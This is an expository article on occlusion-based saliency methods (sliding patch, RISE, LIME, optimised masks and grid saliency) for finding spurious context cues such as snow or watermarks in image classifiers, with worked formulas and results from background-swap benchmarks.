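# Occlusion-based saliency methods for detecting spurious context features in image classifiers

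## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on context?

Occlusion-based saliency methods are used to find which parts of an image a machine-learning model depends on. They cover part of the image, run the model again and record how the output changes. They can help detect when an image classifier recognises an object by its surroundings, a common fault that can make the classifier fail when those surroundings change.

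An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. Suppose one of the classes is "polar bear", and nearly every polar bear in the training photographs stands on snow. The bear is the object, which the label names. Everything else in the image is context, including the snow, the sky, a second animal or a caption in the corner. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction, and also counts the lighting and the spatial arrangement of the scene as context.

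A cue is any feature of the image that a model can use to predict a class. The shape of the muzzle is a cue for "polar bear". Snow is also a cue, but a spurious one, because it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not make the animal a polar bear. Context bias is the link between class and context in the training data, and it can be strong or weak. A spurious cue need not be scenery. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) recounts the case of a model that recognised horses from a watermark left on the pictures by their source.

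### The data, the model and the single image

It is easy to slide from "polar bears usually appear on snow" to "the classifier called this a polar bear because of the snow". Three different facts are in play here, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The training data contain a context bias.
2. The model has learned it.
3. The model used it on this image.

Training a classifier on context alone can give evidence of a bias in the data. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the objects from photographs of nine classes and trained classifiers on what remained. These classifiers labelled roughly 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Dalal and colleagues cite a starker case from PlantVillage, a collection of plant images, in which a model given only eight background pixels per image reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for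 guessing.

Backgrounds contain information about an image's class, but a classifier that also sees the object does not necessarily learn to use it. Xiao and colleagues gave background-only images to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which had been trained on ordinary photographs of a thousand classes. It classified 17.8% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for a classifier trained on such background-only images.

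The claim about a single image is narrower still. A model may have learned that snow goes with polar bears and yet hardly need the snow in a sharp close-up. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give a usable definition for this case. Take an image $x$, a cue $q$, and a matched image $x^{\setminus q}$ that lacks the cue but is otherwise as similar as possible. If $c$ is the class that the model predicts for $x$ and $z_c$ is the score for that class, the effect of the cue is

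$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}).$$

A positive value means that the classifier relied on the cue when it predicted $c$, even if removing the cue doesn't change the predicted label. For example, removing the snow may substantially lower the score for "polar bear" but still leave it the highest. The definition assumes that someone has already identified the cue and can remove it cleanly. Wang and Lu discard image pairs in which the removal fails or leaves conspicuous traces.

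### Changing the background

Testing whether a model has learned a context bias does not require saliency maps. Researchers can keep the object, change the background, and measure accuracy again.

Xiao and colleagues built a test set for this purpose, ImageNet-9, from ImageNet, a photograph collection used to train many image classifiers. It groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) with 450 test images each. They used the GrabCut algorithm to cut each object out along its outline, then placed it on a background from another photograph. In the version called Mixed-Same, that background comes from an image of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class, so it carries no information about the right answer. To test a classifier that predicts the thousand ImageNet classes,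 its outputs must be mapped to the nine broad ones. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) does this by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within each broad class.

Adhikari and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on these versions, using only images in which context filled more than 30% of the pixels. The network scored 95.9% on the original photographs, 89.6% on Mixed-Same and 83.8% on Mixed-Rand.

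The figure to use for reliance on context is the 5.8-point difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images, which Xiao and colleagues call the BG-Gap. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges around the object in both versions, and sometimes a fringe of the old background, so the two differ mainly in whether the background fits the class. The drop from the original images to Mixed-Rand is larger, at 12.1 points, but 6.3 of those points are lost as soon as the object moves to a different background of its own class.

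Only part of that remainder is damage from pasting. Putting an object on a borrowed background also removes details that tied it to its original scene, such as matching light or a leash in somebody's hand. The gap therefore measures reliance on the kind of background that goes with a class, and it can miss reliance on finer context.

Pasting alone can change a classifier's accuracy, though. To check for this, Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers on 800 images changed by more than 8. On a fresh set of photographs, only 14 of 20 classifiers passed.

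The table gives the gap for several classifiers. The last column is the difference between the two before it, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Source | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Adhikari and colleagues | 95.9 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes only | Adhikari and colleagues | 95.8 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 14.5 |
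| EfficientNet | Adhikari and colleagues | 95.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-Base) | Adhikari and colleagues | 96.5 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Xiao and colleagues | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |

These models score within about a point of one another on the original photographs, so those scores don't reveal that one of them loses 14.5 points when the background stops fitting the class. The two measurements of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 differ by more than 7 points on each of the pasted versions, but agree on the gap to within 0.2 points.

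Newer models with about the same ordinary accuracy can also differ in how well they cope with backgrounds. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers of the same design on the same set of about 92 million image-caption pairs, varying only the training objective. The models were about equally accurate with a simple linear classifier on top, but the one trained with the new objective, LeVLJEPA, was more robust to backgrounds than those trained in the style of CLIP, a well-known method that matches images to their captions, or the related SigLIP. For a larger CLIP model, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report a high score of 91.9% on Mixed-Rand in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, but without a Mixed-Same figure for comparison, we can't tell how much the background still lowers the model's accuracy.

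One result suggests that the gap does measure reliance on the background. Xiao and colleagues also trained a classifier on Mixed-Rand images, where the background doesn't predict the class. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so there was almost no gap.

### Context as legitimate evidence

A gap measures reliance on context, which is not always an error. Snow, for example, does make a polar bear more likely. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as a spurious correlation. They show a photograph in which the owners allow a viewer to identify the dog, and another in which the surroundings help identify a spectacled bear whose facial markings are partly hidden. They also cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly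 identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. As an example of misleading context, they give a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow suggests a snow leopard.

On ImageNet-9, a classifier that ignores backgrounds seems to lose fairly little accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained one classifier on Mixed-Rand, where objects are pasted onto random backgrounds, and another on Mixed-Same, where the pasted backgrounds fit the object's class. On original photographs, the first scored 73.2% and the second 75.0%, so the useless backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A classifier trained on originals scored 86.0%, and most of the remaining difference comes with training on pasted images. Nine broad classes are an easy task, and the loss could well be larger where the object is small, blurred or half hidden.

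A cue is spurious if it is not part of what the label means. Using such a cue may or may not do harm, depending on whether the link between class and context holds where the classifier will be used.

### What the background test leaves out

Swapping backgrounds changes all of the context at once. If a classifier stops recognising polar bears when the Arctic background is replaced, the reason could be the snow, the flat horizon, the dark water or another bear. The test therefore helps with detection (establishing whether the model uses context at all) but not localisation (establishing which part it uses).

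The gap is also an average over many images, which hides large differences between combinations of object and background. In Li's experiment, 20 classifiers were on average 51 percentage points less accurate on airplanes pasted over buildings than on the same airplanes over plain grey. Over clouds, the loss was 4 points. For dogs, none of the eight backgrounds changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. Breaking the results down this way narrows the problem to a pair of labels, such as airplane and building, but does not show which features of a building lower accuracy.

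The same test sets can also be used, roughly, to identify single images on which a classifier relies on context. Xiao and colleagues found that a classifier got about 35% of photographs right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, and they describe these as images for which the classifier requires the background. That figure is probably too high, because the count has no Mixed-Same control and the same classifier had already lost 12 points on Mixed-Same.

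The test also requires separating objects from their backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues used an algorithm for this but still had to remove bad cut-outs from the test images by hand. The alternative is to use natural photographs in which the usual link between object and context is absent or reversed, but these photographs can be harder to classify for other reasons. CounterAnimals, for example, contrasts animals on common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, with the same animals on uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. A CLIP model was 15.0 points more accurate on the common set. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out and put them on grey, 8.5 points of the difference remained, so more than half of the original gap probably came from the uncommon set being harder for reasons other than background.

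### Two ways to compute a saliency map

A saliency map scores each part of an image by its importance to one prediction. Unlike the background test, it locates the regions to check in a single image, and it doesn't require a cut-out of the object or a second test set. If the map for a "polar bear" prediction is bright over the snow, someone can then test whether the classifier relies on the snow.

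Gradient-based methods compute the saliency map from derivatives of the model's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes the common methods. Here, $f(x)$ is the score of the class in question.

- The plain gradient is $\nabla_x f(x)$, usually in absolute value: how fast the score changes when a pixel changes very slightly. Its maps tend to be noisy.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise $\delta$ added: $\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\nabla_x f(x+\delta)]$.
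- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x_0$, often all black, to the real one: $(x-x_0)\int_0^1 \nabla_x f(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0))\,d\alpha$, with the multiplication done pixel by pixel.
- Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^{(k)}$ in the last convolutional layer of the network. It weights each by its average gradient $w^{(k)}$, computes $\max(0, \sum_k w^{(k)}A^{(k)})$, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For ResNet-50 the map before enlargement is only 7 by 7 cells.

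All of these produce a picture, and inferring reliance from it takes some care. Adhikari and colleagues applied Grad-CAM and several related methods to classifiers shown ImageNet-9 objects on a black background, which contains no information about the class. More than 30% of the importance in the maps still fell outside the object. They interpreted this as a fault in the methods. Some of it may be real influence from the background, since the black background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 88.1%, and some may be blur from enlarging a coarse grid. The percentage alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

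Perturbation-based methods, including occlusion, change part of the image, run the model again, and take the change in the score as the importance of that part. They compute Wang and Lu's difference $\Delta_q(x)$ for one region after another, so the user doesn't need to know beforehand which region holds the cue.

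## How does covering parts of an image show what a classifier uses?

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings. They trained a convolutional network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, slid a grey square over test images, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position.

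Zeiler and Fergus show results for three images. In one, of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They concluded that the network locates objects. Three images are weak evidence for that, and a drop over the dog's face shows only that the face matters. The drops in the rest of the map show whether the surroundings matter too.

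### The sliding patch

The procedure needs nothing from the classifier except its output:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image $x$ and note $f_c(x)$, its score for the class $c$.
2. Cover a square patch at position $(i,j)$, for example with plain grey, and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one: $S(i,j) = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{\setminus(i,j)})$, where $x^{\setminus(i,j)}$ is the image with that patch covered.
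4. Move the patch by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
5. Colour each position according to $S(i,j)$.

If the score for "polar bear" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the patch covers some snow, $S$ is 0.3 there. A positive value means that the covered region supported the class. A negative value means that the score rose when the region was covered, which can happen when the patch hides a second object that supported another class. A value of zero means that the score was the same without the region, as long as the rest of the image stayed visible.

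Covering pixels means replacing them with other values, and these values can themselves change the classifier's score. Grey is one option, and *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant with random pixel values.

When the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring patches overlap and each pixel gets several values. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a version that adds these values up. Pixels near the edges of the image then tend to get lower totals because fewer patches cover them. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 8, sixteen patches cover a pixel in the middle, but only one covers a pixel in the corner. Watermarks and captions tend to sit in corners, so it is safer to divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that covered it.

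### Patch size, stride and score

A large patch is more likely to hide a whole cue, but the map can't show where in the patch the cue lies. A small patch gives a finer map but may leave enough of the cue visible that the classifier's prediction doesn't change. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019), the number of features covered at once can strongly affect the result. A context region that appears bright at only one patch size needs further checking.

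The stride mostly determines the cost. For a square image $W$ pixels wide, a patch $k$ pixels wide and a stride of $s$, the number of covered images is

$$n = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2.$$

On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch has 7 positions in each direction at a stride of 32, so the map takes 49 runs of the classifier. A stride of 8 gives 25 positions in each direction and 625 runs, and a stride of 1 gives 37,249 runs. Each map also needs one run on the uncovered image. A plain gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass at any resolution. For a single image, 625 runs are manageable, but a test set of 10,000 images would need 6.25 million.

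The map also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. The last layer of a classifier usually produces one unbounded number for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Probabilities are easier to read, but they barely change when the classifier is very confident. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes and the snow in an image adds 4 to the logit for "polar bear". If that logit is 8 higher than the other class's with the snow visible, covering the snow lowers the probability of "polar bear" from 0.9997 to 0.982, which barely shows on a map. If it is only 2 higher, covering the same snow lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. A map of probabilities can therefore miss reliance on context in images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

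Logits avoid this problem, but covering a patch can lower the logit for "polar bear" without changing the prediction, because the probabilities stay the same if every logit falls by the same amount. A better score is often the logit for "polar bear" minus the highest logit among the other classes.

### From a map to a context share

To compare images or classifiers, it helps to reduce each map to one number. Given a mask $O$ that marks the object's pixels, one can add up the drops outside the object and divide by the drops in the whole image:

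$$C = \frac{\sum_{p \notin O} \max(S(p),0)}{\sum_{p} \max(S(p),0)}.$$

$S(p)$ is the average drop for the patches that cover pixel $p$. Setting negative values to zero stops them from cancelling the positive ones.

The context share depends on how much of the image is context. For example, suppose the object fills 9 of a map's 49 cells, and covering an object cell lowers the score by 0.1 while covering a context cell lowers it by 0.01. The context share is $0.4/1.3$, or 31%, although each context cell matters only a tenth as much as an object cell. The share is also 31% if one context cell lowers the score by 0.4 and the other 39 have no effect. The single large drop looks like the effect of a watermark, while the scattered small drops could be little more than noise. Comparing the largest context drop with the average distinguishes these cases.

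Some of the context's share may also belong to the object, because a patch centred just outside the bear's outline still hides part of the bear, and the resulting drop is counted towards the context. Pasting the bear onto a plain background of the same grey as the fill gives an estimate of this error. Covering that background changes nothing, so any remaining context share must come from patches that overlap the bear.

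The drops in the classifier's score from covering patches separately often don't add up to the drop from covering them all together, so even a clean share can't be read as the percentage of the prediction that comes from context.

### When either of two regions is enough

The main failure of the sliding patch is redundancy. Suppose a watermark lies across two cells of the grid. Let $a$ be 1 if the cell with the left half is visible and 0 if it is covered, and let $b$ be the same for the right half. The classifier's score for "cat" is

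$$f = 0.2 + 0.7\max(a,b).$$

When both halves of the watermark are visible, the classifier's score is 0.9. Covering either half alone leaves the score at 0.9, because the other half is enough. Covering both halves lowers it to 0.2. An occlusion map made by covering one half at a time is therefore zero over the whole watermark, even though the watermark raises the score by 0.7.

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an interactive demonstration by Google's PAIR research group, includes a real image classifier that PAIR trained to tell cats from dogs on a dataset in which the cats had a watermark in the corner. On a coarse grid, covering the bottom left corner of a cat picture changes the prediction to "dog". On finer grids, which a user might try in order to get a sharper picture of the bias, the occlusion map no longer highlights that corner. PAIR explains that the method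 covers one box at a time and so misses the effect of covering several together.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Explanations Explain?* that if each of several repeated features is sufficient for the output, removing them one at a time gives all of them zero importance, though equal credit would be more sensible. The plain gradient has the same weakness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives the example of a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero.

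Ordinary photographs often contain redundant evidence for a classification. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet images into 49 patches and blanked or blurred all but a few, searching for small sets that kept at least 90% of the confidence VGG, a convolutional classifier, had on the full image. For about 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough. Many images had at least two such sets that shared no patches, so hiding one set would leave another intact.

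Occlusion is probably more prone to miss a classifier's use of context than its use of the object. A single patch can hide a bear's muzzle, but snow may fill thirty cells of the grid, and any few of them may be enough for the classifier to identify the scene as Arctic. An occlusion map could then be bright over the muzzle and dark over the snow even if the classifier relies heavily on both.

The object and its context can also be redundant. If either the bear or the snow alone is enough for the classifier to predict "polar bear", covering all of the snow does not change the prediction. The classifier did not rely on the snow in this image, in Wang and Lu's sense, so the map is correct on that point. But the classifier has still learned the context bias and may label an empty snowfield "polar bear". Detecting this requires covering the bear and leaving the snow visible.

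A larger patch solves the problem only when the redundant parts are next to each other. Otherwise, the method has to cover several separate regions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid of 49 cells has 1,176 pairs, 18,424 triples and about 563 trillion subsets of all sizes. Methods that cover many regions at once can therefore test only a sample of the combinations.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

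Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered about half the image at a time, at random. Their method starts from a 7 by 7 grid and keeps each cell visible with probability $p = 0.5$. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges and shifts it by a random number of pixels, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time. It then multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts, and runs the classifier. After $N$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

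$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel, here 0.5. Apart from the soft edges, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, this is simply the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

RISE detects the watermark that the sliding patch missed. The score is 0.9 whenever either half of the watermark is visible, so each half has an importance of 0.9. A cell outside the watermark has a lower importance because both halves are hidden in a quarter of the masks, which makes its average score $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.725$. The importance of each watermark half is therefore 0.175 higher than that of an unrelated cell.

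Irrelevant cells therefore get 0.725, not zero. A context share computed from raw RISE values would largely measure how much of the image is context, so the average score over all the masks has to be subtracted from each value first.

RISE's advantage on redundant features also shrinks as the number of redundant cells grows. If any one of $k$ cells is sufficient, each stands out by $0.7 \times 0.5^k$, which is 0.175 for two cells, about 0.02 for five and less than 0.001 for ten. RISE with these settings can therefore find a watermark spread over two cells but miss snow spread over ten. Keeping only a tenth of the cells visible would raise the figure for ten cells to 0.24, but the classifier would then receive almost entirely black images.

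Random sampling also adds noise. In the watermark example, with 100 masks, chance would typically shift the value of an irrelevant cell by about 0.08, nearly half the difference the map is supposed to show. With 4,000 masks, the shift falls to about 0.013. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They acknowledge that the method requires a lot of computation and that its maps are sometimes noisy, especially when objects vary in size. In some of their failure cases, the noise is in the background, where a user looking for context bias could mistake it for a cue.

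Each run of the classifier returns scores for every class, so the same masked images yield a map for each class without further runs. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of sheep for which ResNet-50 also predicted "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data.

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares RISE with the sliding patch and with LIME, another method based on random masks, on ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50. The deletion measure removes pixels in order of their rank in the map, and a low score means that the class probability falls quickly. The insertion measure adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a high score is better. The sliding patch was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time, which determined the number of runs it needed.

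| Method | Runs per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE scored best on both measures, but it used 18 times as many runs as the sliding patch, so its advantage could come from the random masks, the extra computation, or both. Neither measure tests whether a map finds a spurious cue. Fel later roughly halved the computation time of earlier black-box methods by choosing masks from quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which cover the possible combinations more evenly than independent random draws.

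### LIME: superpixels and a linear fit

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works with any classifier, including those for text. For images, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of them and runs the classifier on each result. Then it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score from a list of which superpixels were visible. *GLIME* (2023) writes the fit as

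$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z'}\!\left[\pi(z')\,\big(f(z) - v^{\top} z'\big)^2\right] + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

Here $z'$ has a one for each visible superpixel and a zero for each hidden one, $z$ is the corresponding image, and $\pi(z')$ gives more weight to images that are closer to the original. Each coefficient in $v$ is the importance of one superpixel, and the last term penalizes large coefficients.

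If each half of the watermark is a superpixel, and all combinations are weighted equally, a linear fit with a constant term gives each half a coefficient of 0.35. The two coefficients add up to the full 0.7, which is a more natural answer than two zeros. But if the weights favour images close to the original so strongly that each half is visible in 90% of the weighted sample, each coefficient shrinks to 0.07. If the sample never hid more than one superpixel at a time, LIME would fail in the same way as the sliding patch.

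Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence in text classifiers that removing several words at once identifies the important ones better than removing words one by one. They trained models that used no more than ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. A method that removed one word at a time did badly on decision trees, because changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. LIME, which removes several words at once, recovered more than 90% of the important words on average.

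LIME's explanations of images also depend on how the algorithm divides the image into superpixels. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that this division can go wrong when one object partly hides another, and that noise in the image can change the superpixels and therefore the regions LIME marks as important. If a superpixel joined a white bear to the snow behind it, LIME could not separate the object from its context. Ribeiro and colleagues also give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of visible and hidden superpixels can explain that prediction, because the sepia tone belongs to the whole image. Any method that covers regions has this limit, which matters for context such as lighting. LIME was also slow, and Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time.

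### The husky and the wolf

The best-known example of finding a context cue this way comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. In terms of bias strength, $P(\text{snow} \mid \text{wolf})$ and $P(\text{wolf} \mid \text{snow})$ were both 1. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

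They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After |
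|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This large change suggests that a map can make an obvious context cue visible to people who know what a spurious correlation is. But 12 students had already thought of the snow or the background from the photographs alone. Some of the others might also have noticed the snow if they had looked at the same photographs again without explanations, and the experiment had no control group to test this. Every student saw a classifier that really did use snow, so the experiment did not measure how often LIME's explanations would lead people to suspect a cue that a classifier doesn't use.

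### Object detectors

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to detectors, which draw labelled boxes around objects. Their version, D-RISE, replaces the class probability with a measure of how well the closest box in the masked image matches the original in position and label. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. The maps showed that detectors used context outside the box, such as a tap for a sink or ski poles for skis. As a test, the team trained YOLOv3 on images with a blue dot added at the corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot and the detector reported a hydrant that wasn't there, the map highlighted the dot.

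RISE, D-RISE and LIME draw their masks at random, whereas other methods use optimisation to search for a single good mask. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines one possible target as the smallest part of an image from which a classifier can still make a confident prediction. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) has much the same goal.

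## How does grid saliency find the context that a prediction needs?

Grid saliency starts from an image in which only the object is visible and searches for the least context that restores the model's prediction. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz et al., 2019) introduced the method and tested it on segmentation networks. These networks predict a class for every pixel instead of one class for the whole image, so a classifier needs a slightly different version.

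Covering a region and restoring it can lead to different conclusions about its importance. In the watermark example, covering either half alone left the score for "cat" at 0.9, but with both halves covered, restoring either one raised the score from 0.2 to 0.9. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports the same pattern in a real classifier. For some images, a small patch was sufficient to classify the object but not necessary, since removing it did not lower the classifier's confidence.

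### Masks found by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) turned both questions into optimisation problems in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They gave each pixel a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it, usually by heavy blurring. If $x_m$ is the masked image, their "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction:

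$$\min_m\; \lambda \lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + f_c(x_m).$$

Their "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep it:

$$\min_m\; \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1 - f_c(x_m).$$

Here $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, and $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of area.

Trying every mask would take exponential time, as *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) notes, so Fong and Vedaldi used gradient descent. They computed how the total would change if each mask value changed slightly, moved all the values a small step in the direction that lowered it, and repeated this 300 times. The gradients only help to choose the next mask. The result is an edited image, which anyone can run through the classifier to check the claim. Unlike the sliding patch, however, the optimisation needs access to the model's derivatives.

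If a mask has too much freedom, optimising it can produce patterns that trigger quirks of the network instead of removing evidence. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp artefacts in the sky instead of deleting a pole. To prevent this, they optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask that was enlarged to the size of the image, penalised abrupt changes in it, and randomly shifted it by a few pixels during optimisation.

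One of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks revealed a context cue used by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They then edited the image by hand and confirmed that removing the spoon lowered the score more than removing the jar. They suggested that the training images of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, which seemed to be true of the ones they looked at. This is only one photograph, but the manual check makes it better evidence than the mask alone.

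The preservation game is less useful for finding context because the smallest region that is enough for "polar bear" may be the muzzle, which leaves the snow out of the mask. *What Pixels Are Enough?* suggests how small these regions can be. A vision transformer still gave the target class an average probability of 74% when only the top 10% of the pixels in the paper's maps stayed visible and the rest were filled in. Finding out what the context adds requires keeping the object visible throughout.

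### The context objective

Hoyer and colleagues do this with a request mask $R$, which is 1 on the pixels whose prediction the user wants to explain, usually the object, and 0 elsewhere. A second mask, $M$, determines which context returns. If $a$ is the fill, here an image of one constant colour, the network receives

$$x_{R,M} = x\odot M + \big(x\odot R + a\odot(1-R)\big)\odot(1-M).$$

Pixels inside the request mask keep their original values, whatever the value of $M$. Each pixel outside it becomes $Mx + (1-M)a$, which is the original where $M$ is 1, the fill where $M$ is 0, and a blend of the two when $M$ is in between.

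The method looks for the $M$ that minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 + \frac{\big\lVert R\odot\max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(x_{R,M}),\,0\big)\big\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}.$$

- The first term, $\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1$, is the price of the context that returns.
- The difference $f_c(x)-f_c(x_{R,M})$ is the score that each pixel has lost compared with the full image. In a segmentation network, $f_c$ is a whole map of scores for class $c$, one for each pixel.
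- The maximum with 0 ignores any pixel whose score has risen. The new image only has to match the original score, and gets no credit for exceeding it.
- Multiplying by $R$ keeps only the losses inside the request mask, and dividing by $\lVert R\rVert_1$ averages them, so that a large object does not count for more than a small one.

In a street scene, for example, the request mask might cover a motorcyclist. The network first receives an image of the rider alone on a plain background. If the score for "rider" drops at the rider's pixels, the optimisation restores parts of the scene until the score recovers. In one of Hoyer and colleagues' examples, the optimisation restored the motorbike.

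### The coarse mask and the search

Hoyer and colleagues first applied the method to synthetic images, 64 pixels wide, of handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. The model was a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network. The mask had only 4 by 4 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels, for the same reason that Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask. For each digit, the search ran as follows:

1. Set all 16 cells of $M$ to 0.5, so that the context is half visible.
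2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the 16 values, and change them by one step of gradient descent.
3. Set any value below 0.2 to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 100 steps.
5. Compute the cost of an empty mask, and use that mask instead if it is cheaper.

The clipping in step 3 removes small leftover values. Hoyer and colleagues found that the area penalty alone was generally not enough to remove them. But clipping probably makes early mistakes hard to undo, because a cell that has dropped to zero can return only if a single step raises it above 0.2.

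Step 5 compares the mask with an empty one because gradient descent can end on a mask that has a higher loss than the empty mask, and the map would then show context that the prediction doesn't need. Hoyer and colleagues accept an empty mask as a valid result, meaning that the network can recognise the object without its surroundings. On photographs, the mask was typically empty for large, clearly identifiable objects such as cars and pedestrians.

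With so few cells, the search takes fairly little computation. It uses 100 forward and backward passes, compared with 625 forward passes for the sliding patch at a stride of 8. *What Pixels Are Enough?* optimises a mask at the full resolution of the image, which takes 2,000 steps and about 40 seconds per image.

### A version for classifiers

A classifier returns one score per class for the whole image, so the average over the request mask becomes a single difference. With an object mask $O$ in place of $R$, the objective is

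$$J(M) = \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1 + \max\big(f_c(x)-f_c(x_{O,M}),\,0\big).$$

Hoyer and colleagues tested the context objective only on segmentation networks. This version adapts the objective to classifiers, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on one.

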